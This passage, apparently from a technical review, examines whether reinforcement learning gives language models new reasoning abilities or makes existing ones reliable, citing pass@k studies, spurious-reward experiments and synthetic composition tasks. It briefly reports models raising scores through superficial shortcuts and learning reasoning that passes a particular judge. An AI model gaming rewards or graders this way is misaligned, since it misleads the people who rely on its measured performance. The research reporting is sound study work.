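Despite the name, a low value means good coverage. If an answer makes up 10% of the data and the model gives it a probability of 0.01%, the ratio is 1,000. The answer counts as missed for $N = 100$ but not for $N = 10{,}000$, because 10,000 samples from the model would probably include it.

The loss itself explains why prediction keeps this number low. An answer that the model underrates by a factor of 1,000 costs it 6.9 more than it would cost a perfect predictor, so a model with a low loss can't have many of them. The main theorem makes this precise for a model that fits $n$ training examples as well as possible. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

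$$\text{Cov}_N \lesssim \frac{1}{\log N}\,\min_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\frac{\log M(\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\right\} + \frac{\log M(c\log N) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $M(\alpha)$ is the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class to within $\alpha$ in log-probability, and $c$ is a constant. More data lowers both terms, and a larger $N$ lowers the first. Answer length does not appear explicitly, whereas the total loss on an answer generally grows with its length. A model can therefore have a large total loss on long solutions and still produce them often enough to be useful.

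The theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data exactly. It concerns coverage of the data, so good coverage doesn't help with a problem if the data contain no good solutions to it. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee better coverage. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on a graph-reasoning task, the model's coverage sometimes got worse while its fit to the data kept improving.

They prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a checker picks the best of $N$ answers. For reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

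Clay and colleagues tested that directly. They used reinforcement learning to teach several Qwen models to produce a specific film quotation. The reward was 1 if the exact words appeared and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for rambling. They used 10,000 samples to estimate each model's probability of producing the quotation.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
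| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

These models differ in more than their starting probabilities, but the researchers also raised those probabilities by fine-tuning each model on the quotation. Qwen3-8B then started at 42.8% and reached 100%, and Qwen2-1.5B started at 8% and reached 92.5%. So the models could learn the behaviour once they produced it often enough. A measured 0.00% means that the quotation was too rare to appear in 10,000 samples. Its probability was still above zero, because these models never assign exactly zero probability to any text, but the effect on training is nearly the same.

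There are two ways around this limit. One is to change what the model sees when it generates its attempts. Zelikman and colleagues noticed that STaR stopped improving once the model could solve no new problems, because it learned nothing from failed attempts. For the problems it had failed, they put the correct answer in the prompt and asked the model to write reasoning that led to it. They then removed the answer from the prompt and trained the model on that reasoning as if it had been produced unaided. With the answer in the prompt, the model may be likely to write reasoning that it would almost never produce from the question alone, but that reasoning may also be a justification that no one could have used to find the answer.

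The other way is to reward partial progress. When Clay and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for how closely its output resembled the quotation, its success rate rose to nearly 50%. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem that it solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the correct answer raised that rate to 10.2%, while giving credit for each of five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. Some of the model's solutions combined partial steps differently from the reference solution. Qwen2-7B had mastered the quotation from a similar starting probability without such help, so the starting probability alone does not determine what a model can learn.

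Clay and colleagues conclude that the limit comes from sparse rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself. Their successful runs, however, started from success rates of 0.48% and 3.9%, and the grader for the competition problem already had the main steps of the solution. When they first trained the same model away from the correct answer, so that it started at 0%, it earned increasing partial credit but never solved the problem.

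## Does reinforcement learning create abilities or make existing ones reliable?

An idealised reinforcement learning update multiplies a model's odds of solving a problem, so it can make a rare success common but can't raise a success rate from zero. If real training works this way, it should make a model more reliable on problems the base model sometimes solved, but add few new ones. Testing each model once per problem can't distinguish greater reliability from new ability, because a base model that fails once might succeed on the fiftieth try, so researchers give both the base model and the trained model many attempts.

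### At least one success in k attempts

The measure they use, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly $k$ answers gives a noisy estimate. Researchers usually draw a larger number $n$, count the correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of $k$ would include one of them. If $c_i$ of the $n$ answers to problem $i$ are correct, the estimate over $M$ problems is

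$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain no correct answer. With one correct answer among four, three of the six pairs exclude it, so the estimate for $k=2$ is 50%. This estimator is unbiased, meaning it averages out to the true value over many repetitions. A simpler estimate, which treats 1/4 as the exact success rate and computes $1-(3/4)^2$, gives 44% here and is too low on average.

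Which of two models scores higher can depend on $k$. Suppose one model solves every problem 1% of the time. It scores 1% at $k=1$, but the chance that 256 attempts all fail is $0.99^{256}$, or about 8%, so it scores 92% at $k=256$. Another model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 60% at every $k$. The first model scores higher from $k=92$ onward. Almost anyone would still prefer to use the second model, even though the first can solve problems that it can't.

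### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossing in real models. They compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 8B) with reinforcement learning (RL) models, which were versions of the same models trained with GRPO on mathematics problems, with a correct answer as the only reward. They tested each pair on six mathematics benchmarks, with up to 128 or 1,024 samples per problem depending on the benchmark. Both models received the same prompt, without worked examples.

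The RL models did better with one attempt per problem ($k=1$). The base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts, then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. Two other RL models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, began nearly 30% ahead of their base models on AIME 2024, but the base models still overtook them as $k$ grew. Programming problems and questions about images gave similar curves, though most of those comparisons started from models that had already received some training after pretraining.

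The RL models also solved very few problems that their base models had not. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the RL model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on Qwen2.5-7B and followed both measures:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
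|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss at $k=256$. The next 300 steps raised accuracy on the training problems by 16 points, but scores on new problems rose only 3 points at $k=1$ and fell 4 at $k=256$. This narrowing is modest, and it didn't appear in every case. On the easier MATH500 problems, the RL model after 150 steps was still a point ahead of the base model at $k=256$.

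Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave much the same results. But a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by distillation, on solutions written by a stronger model, scored well above the base model at every $k$, so the network's size doesn't explain the limit seen with reinforcement learning.

A correct final answer can come from bad reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could guess. The base model then had a valid solution for five of six problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the RL model for four of six.

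In a later conference presentation, Yue and colleagues extended the comparison to models with 72 billion weights and to Magistral-medium, a 2025 model they describe as near the frontier, and reported the same pattern. They contrast this pattern with AlphaGo, which discovered a famous Go move that no human would have taught it. In their view, there are so many more possible texts than Go games that a language model has to rely on its pretraining to find any reward, which keeps it near solutions it could already produce.

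### Better sampling in place of training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes likely solutions likelier, it should be possible to get the same effect without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution over whole answers:

$$P_\alpha(y \mid q) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid q)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} P_\theta(y' \mid q)^{\alpha}}$$

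With $\alpha = 4$, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The idealised update with a KL penalty would produce the same distribution if the reward were the answer's log-probability under the existing model. This is therefore equivalent to reinforcement learning that rewards answers for already being likely and doesn't use any information about whether they are correct.

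A simpler method, low-temperature sampling, sharpens each next-token choice separately, which can give different results from sharpening whole answers. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, while another leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. With $\alpha=2$, low-temperature sampling compares $0.4^2$ with $0.6^2$ and picks the second opening 69% of the time. Sharpening whole answers compares $0.4^2$ with $3 \times 0.2^2$ and picks the first opening 57% of the time, because it favours openings that lead to individual answers with high probability.

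No one can compute the sum over all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. Their software writes part of an answer, returns to a random point, rewrites everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version according to how likely the model considers each one. It repeats this as the answer grows. On MATH500 and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the accuracies were:

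| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |

MATH500 is the fairer comparison because the GRPO models were trained only on mathematics. Power sampling recovered most of GRPO's gain on MATH500. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, low temperature alone recovered two thirds of the gain, so much of the apparent improvement in reasoning came from less random sampling. Power sampling also kept the base model's high scores at large $k$, but it needed almost nine times as many tokens per answer.

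Power sampling does not match reinforcement learning (RL) on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base on four years of AIME problems, where RL had raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling gave no consistent improvement over always choosing the most likely token. This was partly a problem with the sampler, because the share of responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. But even on MATH-500, where power sampling did help, the RL models remained 8 to 12 points ahead.

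Zhang and colleagues then generated answers with the base model, but used the RL model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, and at $k=256$ this mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model. The base model could evidently produce most of a correct answer once the RL model had chosen a few of the tokens. Sharpening could not supply those tokens because they were not the ones the base model ranked most likely.

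### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Some models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the change in accuracy on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label by 24.1, rewarding at random by 21.4, and rewarding the right format by 13.8.

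Random rewards should teach a model nothing on average, because each answer is as likely to receive a positive advantage as a negative one. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from random rewards to a bias in GRPO that makes the model's already likely outputs even more likely. Clipping can create such a bias. If it blocks further changes once a token's probability has moved by 20%, a token at 90% can reach that limit only by falling. Clipping therefore limits only its decreases, and random updates raise its probability on average. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how varied a model's output is. If the model's most common approach works better than its alternatives, using it more often raises the score.

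The effect of random rewards depends on the model. They often didn't help Llama 3 or OLMo 2, and Shao and colleagues warn that the gains on Qwen do not reflect improvements in capability. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training leads Qwen to retrieve memorised answers. Model family alone doesn't explain the difference. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards did help Llama on two of the tasks it tested. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that a single OLMo-2 model barely improved early in pretraining, even with correct rewards. Later it improved with correct rewards, and during mid-training some runs reached high accuracy with random ones.

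These experiments are good evidence that a benchmark score can rise for reasons other than what the model learned from the reward. They don't show that the correctness of the reward is irrelevant, because models that gained nothing from random rewards still improved with real ones.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models don't guess uniformly, but a high score at large $k$ on such a test is weak evidence of reasoning.

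It can be hard to tell whether reinforcement learning creates an ability or makes an existing one reliable. Yue and colleagues print one solution from the base model as a correct answer, although it contains two errors. The problem concerns what the residents of a town own. The model uses a valid formula, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later uses 805 where it needs 905. The two errors cancel, so it gets the right answer, 73.

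In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) count an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, a measure they call CoT-Pass@K. They had a smaller language model judge each solution several times, and they themselves read cases where this measure disagreed with Pass@K, which checks only the answer.

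The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL version. With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. With the stricter measure, the RL model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The lead was larger on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training cutoff. It was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, since the base model could solve most of those problems properly given enough attempts. The RL model showed no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics questions and free-form answers, unlike the integer-answer mathematics in the RL training data.

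Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning, assuming that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than flawed reasoning does. For example, suppose 30% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and reach the correct answer 90% of the time, while the rest reach it 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.41. In a large group, GRPO gives sound attempts an average advantage of about +1.0 and flawed ones about -0.4, so sound reasoning becomes more common.

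GRPO stops favoring correct reasoning on a problem once the model always gets the answer right, because every sampled answer then earns the same reward. In the paper's training run, the model eventually answered most training problems correctly almost every time. For the typical problem, about 30% of those correct answers still contained reasoning errors, and further training on the same rewards could not remove them.

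The result also depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned to write reasoning that passes this particular judge. In contrast, Yue and colleagues' manual check found valid solutions from the base model, but it covered only a handful of AIME problems and a smaller model. Neither check establishes how often the base model reasons correctly on the hardest problems.

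Programming benchmarks give clearer evidence, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of the model it was trained from on most versions of LiveCodeBench, even at $k=1{,}024$. Yue and colleagues had found that other RL models lost their lead on programming as $k$ grew. Guessing can't explain that disagreement, so the details of the RL training probably matter.

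Better answers don't guarantee better reasoning. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained models on a scheduling problem and a sequence problem, both with known best solutions, and found that scores often rose because the models adopted superficial shortcuts. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), however, reports an experiment on the hardest level of the MATH dataset in which accuracy rose from 11% to 56% and two measures of reasoning quality rose with it. The results may differ because shortcuts work less well on hard problems.

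### Longer training and harder problems

Nvidia researchers tested another objection to Yue and colleagues' conclusion with ProRL, a 2025 training method. According to Wen and colleagues, the Nvidia researchers suspected that earlier experiments had covered a single subject and stopped before the model began to explore. They trained for much longer and reported new patterns of reasoning, but also acknowledged some losses at pass@k.

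*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) measures new successes directly, using a benchmark of problems that open models fail. The researchers started with 53,682 high-school competition problems and removed those whose answers a program might grade wrongly. They also removed any that a distilled 7-billion-weight model solved within 16 attempts, then randomly sampled the rest. They kept only problems whose answers stronger models could reproduce, as a check that the answers were correct. They then gave each of about 20 models 1,024 attempts per problem. On 181 problems, at least one model failed every attempt. On 41 of these, all 11 of the models they classed as base models did.

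For each starting model, they took the problems it had never solved and gave the further-trained version 1,024 attempts:

| Further-trained model | Method | Problems the starting model never solved | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2% |
| ProRL's model, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 7.8% |
| ProRL's model, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9.6% |
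| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66.4% |

With additional training, ProRL's second version solved two more problems than its first. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that Skywork may have done better because its developers encouraged more varied attempts during training. The comparison with the distilled models is uneven because they had different starting points and a stronger teacher, but it shows that small models can learn to solve many of these problems. The RL models' main difficulty seems to have been finding solutions to learn from.

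Token limits can also make a gain look like a new ability. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 RL models with their starting models, which could all already write long reasoning. It split each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished eight times and got wrong every time. The third part, minus the reverse cases, never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. When the starting model had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from greater reliability. For ProRL's second version, the gain on physics at the token limit used in its training came entirely from finishing in time.

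### Very rare or impossible?

Neither eight nor 1,024 failed attempts show that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, and one with a 0.29% success rate still has a 5% chance. Some of the "new" solutions in MATH-Beyond could therefore be to problems that the starting model would also have solved in another 1,024 attempts.

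Yang examined 121 problems that only the RL model had solved. With 56 more attempts, the starting models solved 87 of them. When Yang generated the answers again, another 22 were no longer solved by the RL model alone. In nine others, the answers differed only in form, which left three problems that only the RL model had solved.

More samples reduce the uncertainty but never remove it, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. Yue and colleagues point out that, with enough attempts, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct proof. We wouldn't normally call that mathematical ability, so the claim that "the base model could already do it" needs a limit on the number of attempts. Experiments on artificial tasks or chess can avoid part of this problem by controlling what the model sees in pretraining.

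The distinction between creating abilities and making them reliable also becomes less clear for long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and the model can't recover from an error. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the proof about once in $10^{46}$ attempts, which is too rare to ever observe. Raising the reliability of each step to 99.9% increases the success rate to 37%. The model could already do every step, but it can now complete a proof that it could not have completed in practice before. Small gaps at pass@1,024 on short competition problems are weak evidence about this effect.

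Most of the models in these studies have 32 billion weights or fewer. In 2026, much stronger systems solved open mathematical problems. These problems had no recorded solutions to repeat, so models can produce answers that people have not written down.

Such results do not show which stage of training made them possible. The model may have learned all the individual steps in pretraining, with reinforcement learning making them reliable enough to combine. Or reinforcement learning may have taught it methods that appear nowhere in the pretraining text. Long written reasoning, repeated attempts and human guidance can also contribute to the results. To separate these influences, a laboratory would have to test the model from before reinforcement learning on the same problem, with the same tools and number of attempts.

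## Can reinforcement learning combine learned procedures into new ones?

A model that starts using a procedure after reinforcement learning may have learned it from a few pages of its pretraining text. Nobody can search trillions of tokens for every possible wording of a procedure. Sampling the base model can't show that the procedure was absent either, since even 1,024 failures don't rule out a rare success. Researchers need to know exactly what the training data contained to tell whether a procedure is new or was already in the base model but rarely used.

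In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) therefore generated the entire pretraining corpus themselves. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial language of letter strings, in which a program can check every step that a model writes.

### Rewriting strings of letters

The language has 20 letters. Each letter has one to three replacement strings, and no two letters share a string. An expansion replaces a letter with one of its strings, and a contraction does the reverse. For example, if *a* expands to *bc*, then *bc* contracts to *a*.

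The pretraining text consists of random chains of 5 to 50 steps, with no goal. Each step applies exactly one rule and gives the word before the change, the change and the word after it. The next step starts from the new word.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers pick a letter, expand it several times and give the model the resulting word. The model has to contract the word back to the original letter. It earns a reward of 1 if its steps have the right format, follow on from one another and end in the right letter, and 0 otherwise. An answer can earn a 1 even if some of its steps break the rules of the language.

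The model can write at most 256 tokens. At difficulty level 1, the shortest solution that uses single contractions fits within this limit. At level 2 it is one step too long, at level 3 two steps, and so on up to level 5. The training problems came only from levels 1 to 3, with 60% from level 1.

To solve the harder problems, the model has to skip steps. Suppose that *ae* contracts to *c* and *bc* contracts to *a*. Starting from *bae*, the model would normally write *bc* and then *a*, but it can save a step by writing *a* directly. This is valid because it gives the same result as applying the two rules in sequence, but no step in the pretraining text combines rules this way. The model can also apply two independent contractions at once. If *dff* contracts to *b*, for instance, it can go from *dffae* to *bc* in a single step. Abdulsalam and colleagues call the sequential kind a macro contraction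 and the simultaneous kind a parallel contraction, and they count every other departure from the rules as invalid.

### Combined steps appear late and spread

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of 80 new problems at least once in 1,024 attempts at each. It solved 10 of the 16 problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3, and none at levels 4 and 5, the two hardest, despite 32,768 attempts at those levels. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, although its training had included none that hard.

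At first, training mainly made the model better at single contractions. Macro contractions became more common from about iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single ones by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions appeared later still.

The researchers also measured whether the model reused macro rules, such as *bae* to *a*, by recording the checkpoint at which each rule first appeared and counting its later uses. The model kept finding new rules throughout training, fastest at around iteration 10,000. By the end, most of its macro contractions used rules that had already appeared at earlier checkpoints. This is a clear case of iteration across weight updates, because the model solves new problems with procedures it learned earlier in training.

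The result is consistent with the calculation in which a success rate of zero stays at zero, because that calculation treats each problem separately, while a network uses the same weights for all of them. A macro contraction that earns a reward on an easier problem also becomes more likely on harder ones.

The new procedures were not random discoveries either, because the software sampled only from the model's five most likely tokens at each position during training. The first macro contractions must therefore have consisted of tokens that the model already ranked fairly high, even though no training example had combined them this way.

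### Why copying successful answers was not enough

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on the same problems using rejection fine-tuning. Rejection fine-tuning and GRPO both sampled four answers per problem and used the same reward, batch size and optimiser. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first, especially on easier problems, but then levelled off. GRPO overtook it and kept improving, with the largest advantage on the hardest problems.

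The copy failed even though it wrote many steps that were not in the original rules. Most of those steps were invalid. The GRPO model wrote far fewer invalid steps and many more valid combinations.

Because GRPO also learns from the failures, it can filter out invalid steps. Suppose that $n$ of $G$ answers to a problem succeed, and that a certain rewrite appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Whether GRPO makes the rewrite more or less likely depends on the sign of

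$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Suppose two of four answers succeed, and an invalid rewrite appears in one success and both failures. The fraction of successes containing the rewrite minus the fraction of failures containing it is 1/2 - 2/2 = -1/2, so GRPO makes the rewrite less likely. A valid combination that appears in both successes and neither failure scores +1, so GRPO makes it more likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains on the successful answers in full, including the invalid rewrite.

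This calculation gives only the direction of the update and ignores clipping and the KL penalty. The two methods differ in this way only because the groups are small. The filter also works only if invalid steps tend to lead to wrong answers, because GRPO would reinforce an invalid shortcut that reliably ended in the right letter.

### What the model needed from pretraining

When both expansions and contractions were possible, the generator of the pretraining text gave each contraction four times the weight of an expansion. With three possible expansions and one possible contraction, the chance of a contraction was 4/7, instead of the 1/4 that equal weights would give. This made contractions more common and more likely to follow one another.

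Abdulsalam and colleagues varied this weight to see which effect mattered. After pretraining with low weights, reinforcement learning never reliably produced macro or parallel contractions. Higher weights made both appear earlier and more often. The researchers then created a corpus with about as many contractions as the corpus with a weight of 2, but fewer in a row. The model trained on it did about as badly as the model trained with a weight of 1.

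So the model needed examples of consecutive contractions before it could learn to merge them. The pretraining text never contained the step from *bae* to *a*, but it could contain the two steps that make it up, one after the other. Reinforcement learning merged the two steps into one.

### Circuits in a larger model

Abdulsalam and colleagues' example grammar has 38 rules, which allow only about 200 two-step combinations, so the model could have memorised them one by one. To test whether reinforcement learning can teach a more general operation, they used Boolean circuits and a model about a hundred times larger, Qwen3-4B. A Boolean circuit computes true or false from its inputs through a series of gates such as AND and OR. The model has to simplify each circuit, and a basic step removes one gate.

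Qwen had probably learned some Boolean algebra in pretraining, so the researchers replaced the names of the gates with meaningless tokens. They fine-tuned the model on examples that taught it what the tokens meant and how to remove one gate at a time. None of these examples showed the combined steps that the researchers later analysed. They then trained the model with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer and limiting each response to 128 tokens.

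The test had 40 new circuits at each of five levels. Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of the 40 circuits whose basic solution fitted within the limit, but it rarely solved harder ones even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits out of 40 at each of the four harder levels within 16 attempts. Each of these solutions used at least one valid combined step, and a check of every step found no solution that relied on an invalid one.

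The researchers then looked at particular combinations. XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true, so "Y XOR Y" is always false and "Y XOR NOT Y" is always true.

| Combined step | Needed during GRPO training | Circuits where the model used it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
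| (X AND Y) OR X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed with every circuit, so the model can't have memorised these steps as fixed strings. It also transferred what it had learned to the third combination, which resembles the first two because part of the expression has a constant value. It never used the last combination, a rule called absorption, which works differently. Absorption appears in textbooks, so Qwen had probably seen it in pretraining. If the model had only been recalling Boolean algebra, we might expect it to use absorption too.

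### Does the token limit explain the result?

With such a tight limit, the model can solve a harder problem only by combining steps, so the reward favours compression almost directly. The limit acts like a penalty on long answers, because it rewards leaving steps unwritten, as when a model goes straight from *bae* to *a* without writing *bc*. The combinations can still be new, because the model has to learn which steps it can safely merge. But models usually have much more room to write, so they have less incentive to compress.

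In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model can combine learned procedures when its output length is not tightly limited. The model could write up to 8,192 tokens about short strings. They created 25 functions that change a string and gave them meaningless names. For example, one function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another removes vowels. Applied in that order, they turn "tihess" into "tihes" and then "ths".

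Llama 3.1 8B Instruct first learned the functions one at a time. It solved problems with the definitions in the prompt, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on its correct answers with the definitions removed. In the second stage, it trained on some of the functions without their definitions. The test combined the other functions, which the model had trained on only in the first stage.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
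|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on problems with four functions from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two. Compounding errors explain only part of the fall in accuracy as functions are added. At 80% accuracy per function, the model would get 64% of pairs, 51% of triples and 41% of four-function problems right, compared with the roughly 15% it achieved on four.

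On hard problems with five functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. With one or two functions, the lead shrank as attempts increased, as it did for Yue and colleagues on ordinary benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues argue that such benchmarks can hide new skills because the base model can already solve most of the problems. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) interprets Yuan and colleagues' result as a sign that a model may be able to learn a task without sampling a complete solution, if it already has the parts.

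Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also changed the kinds of errors the model made. On problems with three functions, more than half of the starting model's answers left out part of the combination, and over a third got wrong how the functions fitted together. After training, the model no longer left out any functions, and most of its remaining errors came from applying a single function incorrectly.

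Rejection fine-tuning did badly here even though the researchers repeated it with new answers from the improved model, so fresh data alone was not enough. This fits Abdulsalam and colleagues' explanation that failed answers contain useful information. But the comparison is less closely matched than theirs because the two methods used different learning rates and batch sizes.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) also found that supervised training on combinations generalised poorly. The questions in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* required a model to combine facts from its training with facts in the prompt, all about invented people. A model fine-tuned on such questions answered 90% correctly when they followed a familiar pattern, but only 18% when they involved a kind of relation missing from the training questions.

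### What has to be in the practice problems?

Yuan and colleagues' model learned to combine functions only when its reinforcement learning included combinations. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found something similar on a version of the same string tasks. After supervised training on three-step problems, their model solved 4.8% of new four-step ones. Reinforcement learning on single operations raised this to 14.8%, while the same amount of reinforcement learning on three-step problems raised it to 42.6%.

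In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) saw the same difference when models had to insert and delete items in data structures such as arrays and search trees. Practice on single operations did little to improve performance on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, but practice on sequences also improved single operations. In a sequence, the model has to work from its own earlier results, and practice on separate operations may not cover the situations this creates.

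The ability to combine procedures can also transfer to a different task. Yuan and colleagues tested this with Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as using 95, 14 and 18 to make 99 (95 + 18 - 14). A model that had learned the basic skills for both the string task and Countdown solved about 17% of Countdown problems with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and training that also included pairs of functions raised it to 35%. None of this reinforcement learning involved Countdown. A model with the same string training but without the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

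Combinations of the same depth can differ in difficulty. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked the structure of Countdown solutions during reinforcement learning. Their models mastered balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c - d), before deeply nested ones. They continued to struggle with expressions that have most of their operations on the right, such as a - (b × (c + d)).

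Yuan and colleagues' model may have learned something about combining functions during pretraining. Llama's pretraining data includes code, in which functions are often nested. The first stage of fine-tuning then trained the model on only one function at a time. Reinforcement learning may partly have restored an ability that this fine-tuning had suppressed. Abdulsalam and colleagues raise a similar concern, so they controlled the pretraining data.

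*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) and *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) both found that a model's mastery of individual procedures may not be enough for reinforcement learning to teach it to combine them. In Ma and Anand's experiments, reinforcement learning also failed to get models to combine procedures in longer programs, and its advantage on shorter ones disappeared at 256 attempts.

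### Sudden success after long failure

The models described so far could all sometimes solve the easier training problems. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) instead started from problems that a model had never solved. Their paper, *RL Grokking Recipe*, turns the computer game Manufactoria into a small programming language that no model could have seen. In one family of puzzles, the model has to write a program that accepts a sequence of colours only if it contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

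GRPO made no progress when it rewarded only programs that passed every test, because all the attempts earned zero. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding the share of tests each program passed. This reward stopped helping after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct. They then went back to rewarding only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps before it suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

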